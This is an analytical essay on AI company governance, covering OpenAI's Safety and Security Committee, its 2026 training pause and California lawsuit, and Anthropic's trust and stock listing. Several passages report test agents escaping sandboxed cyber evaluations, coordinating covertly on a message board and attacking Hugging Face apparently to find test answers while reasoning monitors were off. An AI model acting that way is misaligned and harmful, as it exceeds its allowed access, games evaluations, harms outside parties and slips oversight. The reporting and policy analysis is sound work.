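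Some of the other nine have business ties to the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a firm that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20bn contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman and D'Angelo, who is still a director, personally held shares in Cerebras. These interests mean that some directors would gain when OpenAI buys more computing power and lose if it stopped for long, though they don't give anybody a direct reason to release a dangerous model.

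OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, so nobody outside the company knows which decisions the clause covers. It might cover only the release of new models, or also how engineers run an internal test or a contract with the Pentagon. The agreement that gives the SSC its approval right would probably clarify some of this, but OpenAI has not published it or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

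The committee also seems to have very little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anybody to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 that the PBC "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. This arrangement also leaves the SSC dependent on the company's managers to tell it what is dangerous, much as the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 was.

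### The record before the summer of 2026

The best evidence that the SSC has changed anything is Kolter's testimony in the same trial. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which had also delayed a release. He added that nobody had pushed back.

OpenAI therefore waited when a body with no duty to investors told it to. No public benefit clause outside AI has been shown to achieve as much, but Kolter did not give the models, the dates or the length of the delays. The committee has had its present powers since September 2024, so one or both delays may predate the charter clause. It is also unclear why managers did not resist. They might have accepted an expensive delay because they respected the committee, or they might have agreed because a few days made little difference and they had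 doubts of their own.

During the same period OpenAI loosened some of its other safety commitments. Its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was first published in 2023. It sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are and sets the safeguards for each level. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53, a California law, and with a European code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework. The new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches the highest risk level. It also mostly applies to models released to the public, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally.

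OpenAI's most demanding promises were now the ones it could break without punishment under this law, although the Preparedness Framework remained in force. A company's lawyers usually put less into a document that a state can enforce. OpenAI had also not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite undertaking to review it every year, so the framework did not describe the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release. In about two years OpenAI had also dissolved four safety teams, the last of them, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, just before the events of July.

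The annual report to the public should make all this easier to judge. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The coalition wants the report to disclose when the SSC has used its powers, what staff the SSC has and whether it would keep its rights after a stock market listing. The coalition also wants to know whether OpenAI still stands by its promise in the OpenAI Charter to stop competing with a safer rival that is close to AGI. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, and the version on OpenAI's website still contains the promise.

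### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, in enclosed environments with no access to the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, apparently in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for two months:

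- **May:** Agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed but did not understand what it meant.
- **27 June:** Staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, wiped the message board in the process and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
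- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Only after this did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have delayed a test result. Monitoring it properly would have taken more effort, but not much, because OpenAI already had tools that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. It did not run them on these evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said staff had underestimated the system. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

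These events look like the work of a busy organisation that did not take its own warnings seriously, and nothing in them resembles a board weighing $3bn against the public's safety and choosing the money. Haste may well have contributed, and haste in this industry has a lot to do with money. But the charter clause could not have helped much, because it governs what directors may consider, whereas the people who advised against stopping the test were responding to an alert. There is no public evidence that anybody told the SSC about the message board or the June warning. The committee's power to halt a release was also of no use, because the damage came from models that OpenAI had not released.

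The SSC has authority over safety practices in "model development" as well as release. It could have asked which internal tests ran without monitoring and demanded an end to them. A committee with a few full-time engineers of its own might have done so. OpenAI has since said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation into the incident.

Like OpenAI's models, models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. Meta, which is investor-controlled, and the two PBCs, OpenAI and Anthropic, made related mistakes within a few months of each other, which suggests that the companies' objectives had little effect on these mistakes.

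### The pause

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then let projects resume one at a time. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

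OpenAI made the larger announcement on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

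OpenAI ended the hold on 28 August, when it restarted the large run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that the company's safeguards were now good enough for a release. Two days later, less than four weeks after first saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses got it at first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

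OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total. Astra's training used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would have cost roughly $100m, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. That is about 0.05% of the value of the Foundation's stake. The true figure was probably lower, since smaller training runs continued and OpenAI moved much of the computing power to safety research.

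The monitoring will cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, so every $1bn spent on running them requires about $200m more for monitoring. The loss from delaying later models is harder to estimate, and OpenAI's executives declined to predict how long the delays would be.

Altman, Pachocki and Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment, explained the pause to the press, and OpenAI presented it as a company decision in everything it published. Its three announcements do not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board or the charter. OpenAI had just suffered the worst safety failure in its history and had every reason to advertise strong independent oversight, so its silence suggests that the committee did not play a leading part, though it may have privately approved the plan or even insisted on it.

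### Why OpenAI paused

Most reporters attributed the pause to the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) explains that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise says the framework required the slowdown on Astra.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI's post of 18 August implies that the two-week pause was already over. If so, the pause began no later than 4 August. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra on 7 August and said it had reached that conclusion the night before. The framework therefore explains the restrictions on Astra from that date, and perhaps the long hold on the largest run, but probably not the start of the two-week pause. The pause began soon after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI later said it came "after" the incident.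 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the pause to the escape.

OpenAI's managers told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI continues to pause frontier model training"), reports that Altman said no single event had decided the matter. He said that capabilities had improved faster than researchers expected and that several findings pointed to varying degrees of misalignment, meaning that models were not behaving as intended. According to Forkast, Altman had already said on a podcast on 28 July that OpenAI might need to slow down. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's leaders had become more worried about the risk before the framework required them to act.

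The framework also gave little guidance on when the pause should end. OpenAI had planned to update it before any model became Critical but had not, so there was no agreed list of safeguards for a model like Astra. The company wrote the standards during the pause and then judged that it had met them. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising at the moment of need. If a rule specifies when to stop but not what must happen before restarting, the people losing money from the stop decide how long it lasts.

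Outside pressure may have contributed to the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. This call for restraint is striking because in 2023 OpenAI's employees had defeated a board that was trying to protect its power over safety. Managers who depend on scarce researchers have to take such demands seriously, whatever the charter requires.

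TechSpot reports that just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that would not slow down. His threat probably came too late to have caused the two-week pause, though it may have affected how OpenAI presented it. State officials had been involved for longer. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

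One commenter in the thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggests, without offering evidence, that OpenAI was doing badly financially and wanted an excuse. The commenter argues that investors forgive prudence more readily than incompetence because prudence is temporary. But delaying its best new product would also be risky for a company short of revenue, and OpenAI released Astra sixteen days later. Nor has anybody produced evidence that OpenAI lacked the computing power to continue training.

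A company run purely for its shareholders would very likely have paused too, because the pause protected OpenAI as well as the public, at a fairly modest cost. Suppose another escape would cost OpenAI $10bn in damages, lost customers and a delayed stock market listing, and a pause would cost $500m. The pause would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of another escape by more than five percentage points. A reduction of that size was easy to believe, because the agents had already escaped OpenAI's containment once and gone unnoticed for a week.

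Competition encouraged both caution and speed. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. By early September, Fortune was describing pauses at both companies and a contest in which each tried to look more careful without losing customers to the other's better models. A short, well-publicised pause followed by a major release helps a company do both.

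### A cheaper model that may be harder to watch

Astra's design may test the safety clause better than the pause does. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that OpenAI used a new method to make the model more efficient, and that some safety experts fear the method will hasten the day when people can no longer follow an AI agent's reasoning. OpenAI relies on reading that reasoning to catch agents that misbehave, and it had just traced part of the July failure to monitoring that was switched off.

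If the critics are right, OpenAI accepted a lasting loss of oversight in return for a cheaper and more capable model. The clause was designed for such choices between safety and money, and here the safer option would have been expensive and brought shareholders little in return. OpenAI could answer that the model, Astra, is safer overall. It reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident when its usual safeguards were off, and that Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

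These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they measure how the model behaves. The critics are worried about whether anybody will notice if a later model behaves badly. A director who considered only the mission might reasonably have accepted the trade-off. The public cannot tell whether any director considered it, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether it treats model design as a "safety and security" issue. According to Last Week in AI, Altman said that the Trump administration had formally reviewed Astra before its release. The SSC should have reviewed it too, but OpenAI did not describe that review in its account of how it prepared the model for release.

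### California's lawsuit

Bonta, who had negotiated the memorandum, opened an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*).

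Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had told the public about only 27. The state alleges that this and other conduct broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which in law means interference with rights that a whole community shares.

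Neither of these grounds depends on OpenAI's mission, so Bonta could have brought the same claims against an ordinary company. He also had a signed agreement containing the mission-only rule, and could have taken a dispute under it to the same court. To win on that rule, he would probably have had to prove what directors considered when they made a decision, or that they had made one at all, which is much harder than comparing 80 with 27.

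OpenAI's public promises may still be used against it in court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's statements about safety and security deceptive. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. Consumer law can therefore give stated commitments some legal force, even where nobody can enforce the charter, but this gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise promising less.

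The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5bn. The Foundation would pay its share with money it holds for the benefit of humanity. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. The California Attorney General argues in a press release about the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Delaware's judges prefer to let regulators deal with this kind of problem, in which a company imposes costs on outsiders.

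OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. On the day of the lawsuit, it also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research groups would begin examining its models and monitoring from inside the company. It had said in August, before the suit, that it intended to involve outsiders.

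After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also wrote to California's governor in favour of stricter rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Concern for the public could explain the letter, but so could shareholders' interests. OpenAI had already committed to paying for much better controls of its own, so its shareholders would gain if competitors had to bear the same expense.

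## Anthropic's charter, trust and stock market listing

OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when safety is at issue. Anthropic's directors have the ordinary duty of directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), which is to balance three interests as they see fit. Anthropic relies more on who its directors are. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven founders have held a majority of the votes on almost everything else. Investors would find it very hard to force the company to make an unsafe release, but it is less clear who could stop the founders if they wanted to make one.

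### The words in the charter

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer, looked at later versions that an outside researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. All of those up to 2024 replace this aim with "the long term benefit of humanity", and the documents for the 2026 listing keep the new wording.

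The newer wording gives slightly more support to a director who wants to wait, because it gives directors a reason to compare this year's gains with harm that might come decades later. But neither version puts safety above anything else, and under both, directors decide what "responsibly" means.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in daily decisions, because good safety research requires the most capable models, and commercial success helps pay for them. This view broadens the clause further, because almost any profitable product would then also serve the charter.

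### Why the founders wanted a trust

Anthropic explained in the same 2023 announcement why it thought PBC status was not enough. Only shareholders can hold a PBC's directors to account, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but members of the public who might suffer from its products cannot.

The founders' answer was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder". An early version, a committee, appeared in the company's first investment documents in 2021. The trust followed in 2023, with five seats for trustees and Class T stock, which lets it elect directors. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them, for example, to make sure that the company's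 leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first.

The trust has the same legal purpose as the company. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' financial interests with everyone else's interests, so neither the trust nor the company is required to put safety first.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic (2026) put it when a new trustee joined in January. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) adds in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees can serve any number of terms and must tell the board's nominating committee about an appointment in advance.

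Only one of the original five trustees remains: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others in October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who had joined in January, was no longer a trustee.

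None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is known for that work, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary on the prospectus, describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without a technical background would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the same weakness.

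### How the trust gained a majority and lost it

The trust has held a single Class T share since September 2026, when Anthropic combined the trust's original 1,000 shares into one. The trustees use it to elect and remove their own group of directors. The share has no expiry date and pays nothing, so releasing or delaying a model does not affect the trust financially. Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain major steps, such as the sale of most of the company's shares or the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

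The trust gained its board seats in stages. In 2023 Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinises AI developers, analysed the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* and expected the trust to gain the right to elect two of five directors in July 2024 and three of five that November. A comment on the article quotes the final deadline as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6bn, whichever came first.

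On 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's directors now made up a majority of the board. If AI Lab Watch read the charter correctly, the trust had already been entitled to a majority for about seventeen months.

The trust's majority lasted only a few weeks, until Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May and left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous study of the charter in force in early October, found that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had still not filled the seat in late October, when the company was preparing to list. It would presumably have moved faster if it had considered its majority an urgent safeguard, although good directors for a company of this size may be hard to find.

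Investors have some power to change or end the trust, but Anthropic has revealed little about how. In 2023 it wrote that the trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and that it had therefore added "failsafe" provisions. These let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

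The charter does not supply them. AI Lab Watch reported that an earlier version required a special level of approval and the votes of at least 75% of the board to change the section on the trust's stock. The version that loops examined has no override, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. loops infers that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before the listing"), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also complained that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms.

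AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians nobody can remove, see the provision behind this concern as a strength. Fortune (2026) reports that the provision is one reason they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI.

### The listing

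Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reports that the sale was larger than SpaceX's. The final public offering was 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5bn. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26bn of stock privately. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

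Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of stock, which separate votes from money almost completely.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
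| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' new share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share would continue, so the trust would become much more powerful after the founders left.

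Founders of companies with no public mission want this kind of control too. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders might have taken a majority of the votes whatever their charter said, so their majority is poor evidence that the public benefit clause affects anything.

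The founders' financial position is more unusual. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20bn at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. If a long delay cut the share price by 2%, each founder would lose about $400m on paper, but only about $80m of that would come from the shares he or she means to keep. A founder with plans for the $16bn pledged may still mind losing some of it, as the OpenAI Foundation might mind a fall in the value of its stake.

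Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. According to Bilanz, the fund can donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. At $83 a share it is worth about $70bn, which could do a great deal of good, though the same 2% fall would reduce its value by $1.4bn. The fund lets the public benefit from Anthropic's success, but its shares carry no general votes, so it gives the public no say in how the company pursues that success.

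Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, also without general votes. Their lack of votes may not protect the mission from them. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 but still helped to defeat the board, because OpenAI could not work without Microsoft's servers. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900bn over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay, though he found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

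Anthropic could afford to delay new models for now. About $70.7bn of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131bn on hand before the listing. The money raised in the listing brings the total to about $248bn, enough for three and a half years of payments at that rate. The later commitments are harder to meet without fast growth, so the pressure to release new models will probably increase.

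### Counting the votes on a disputed release

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who "actually gets to say no" when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. Suppose the founders want to release a new model that would raise Anthropic's sales by a tenth, but the trustees think it is too dangerous. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, so a three-month delay would cost about $1.7bn in sales.

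The trustees have no vote on the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The powers Anthropic has described are to choose directors, give advice and receive notice of certain steps, although Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions. To stop the release, the trustees need four of the seven board members to vote to order managers to wait.

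Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains who fills the seven board seats. The trust elects three directors, and other shareholders elect three more in the general vote, where the founders have their majority. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove this director, and the founders will probably control that committee. Stock exchanges usually want independent directors on such a committee. Nasdaq makes an exception for a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds most of the votes, and Anthropic qualifies.

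凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) ("Anthropic about to list"), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, says that if the committee refuses the trust's choice of director, or refuses to let the trust remove the director without alleging misconduct, the question can go to a vote of the employees. The charter that loops described in early October gave the trust four seats and mentioned no such condition. The listing may therefore have weakened the trust, although an unpublished voting agreement could already have contained a similar limit.

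Assume that the three shareholder-elected directors side with the founders. The result then depends on the trust's own directors.

| Position of the trust's directors | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The company waits |
| The seventh director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | No majority to stop it, so the release goes ahead |
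| One of the trust's other three directors sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead unless the trust replaces that director in time |

In the third row, the release would go ahead even if Amodei had no tie-breaking vote, because managers who already have permission to sell models do not need a new majority to continue. The board was in roughly this position from May until at least late October 2026.

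A trust that lost the vote would have several remedies, all of them slow or uncertain:

- It could try to persuade the board and the founders, since advising them is part of its job.
- If one of its three unrestricted directors had voted for release, it could replace that person without anybody's consent. The new director would still owe duties to the company and could not simply follow the trustees' orders.
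- It could try to remove the seventh director. Voting for a profitable release is not misconduct, so the committee could refuse and put the matter to the employees. If the trust won, the vote would be 3–3, and it would still need a replacement whom the committee or the employees would accept.
- It could look for a shareholder willing to sue. The trust itself probably cannot enforce the balancing duty, because its single share, with no claim on profits, falls short of Delaware's threshold. Any investor with about 24,100 Class A shares, worth $2m at the offer price, now passes the test, but would still have to overcome the statute's protection for directors.
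- The trustees could resign or speak publicly, unless a duty of confidentiality prevented them.

The employees could decide the outcome. Their Class E shares pay nothing, but many also own ordinary stock that would probably rise with a successful release. OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom the board distrusted. But some Anthropic employees signed the 2026 letter asking for a way to slow AI development. If the employees believed the trustees, they could help the trust prevail against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz points to the opposite case, in which the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

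If instead the founders wanted to hold the model back and public investors wanted it released, the founders would almost certainly win. The investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote and no influence over the trust's seats, so they cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. They could sue, but a board that had considered the danger and the cost would have an easy defence.

The listing probably also made it harder for outside investors to end the trust. If the supermajority in the failsafe provisions is measured in general votes, they cannot reach it without the founders. If it is measured in shares, regardless of votes, Amazon and Google, which together hold 28%, could still have considerable influence over the outcome.

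### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that its directors must balance their financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public benefit. It does not promise that the mission comes first. Lichtenberg quotes a warning that Class A shareholders' votes will generally not affect any result, including the election of directors. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", terms few companies have used to describe their own work to investors.

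Anthropic seems to have been less direct about what safety might cost shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as accepting that the company does not fully maximise profits, while "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal business. That may have helped to sell the shares, but a plain warning that the company might give up $10bn for the public's sake would have made it harder for shareholders to argue that it had misled them if it later did so.

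Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. By his account, Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any pause to cover the whole industry. This position is compatible with concern for the public, since waiting achieves little if a rival releases a similar model. But a company that cared only about its shareholders would also refuse to pause alone, so the refusal is little evidence of Anthropic's objective.

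### Protection from investors, and from whom else?

The argument for Anthropic's structure is that it blocks the usual way shareholders defeat a company's mission. The investor campaigns at Danone and Etsy, which ended with new chief executives, could not have succeeded against founders with 50.1% of the votes and a trust that elects most of the board. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could not refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to refuse such an offer, and a buyer would also have to persuade the founders.

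Gadinis is more doubtful about the trust. He observes that it "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers, and that it may be unable to remove a majority when it disagrees with them. The count above supports him, because the trust can reliably control only three of the four votes it needs.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, points out that a public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. She thinks people in Silicon Valley can easily persuade themselves that their work is good for humanity, and she told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, trustees would have no agreed standard to cite if they wanted to accuse the founders of abandoning the charter.

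These criticisms concern the danger that the founders themselves judge a risk badly or come to want growth too much. They do not weaken the claim that the structure keeps investors at a distance. The structure protects the founders' judgment in both cases, so the company's caution depends mainly on what they believe. The trust adds a check on the founders that could matter in a close vote, and more so once some of them have left. Gadinis also expects the stock market to help in one respect, because a listed company has to answer many more questions from outsiders.

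There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. Its known actions are appointments, and its recent choices for the board include the chief executive of Novartis, a co-founder of Netflix and a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The trustees may have objected in private, or the founders may have avoided proposals they expected the trustees to dislike. But at least one person has testified under oath that OpenAI's SSC twice asked for a delay and got it, and nobody has given comparable evidence about Anthropic's trust.

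## Anthropic's decisions when safety cost it money

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. The same day the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company stop restricting how the military used its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused two days later and lost its Pentagon business. In April it withheld its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale.

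Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Keeping the promise might one day have meant losing its place among the leading developers. But it accepted the losses from refusing the Pentagon and from holding back Mythos. Anthropic had the same public benefit charter throughout, and there is no public sign that the charter or the trust determined any of these decisions.

### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for instance, access to it substantially raised the risk that somebody would deliberately cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level had its own security measures and conditions for release.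 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold.

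The 2023 text made little allowance for competitors. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, but it added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government proposal, says the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

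Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote in that year's version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment unconditional.

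### A rule that changed what Anthropic did

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Its main concern was that a model might help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Engineers had to fit these into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked.

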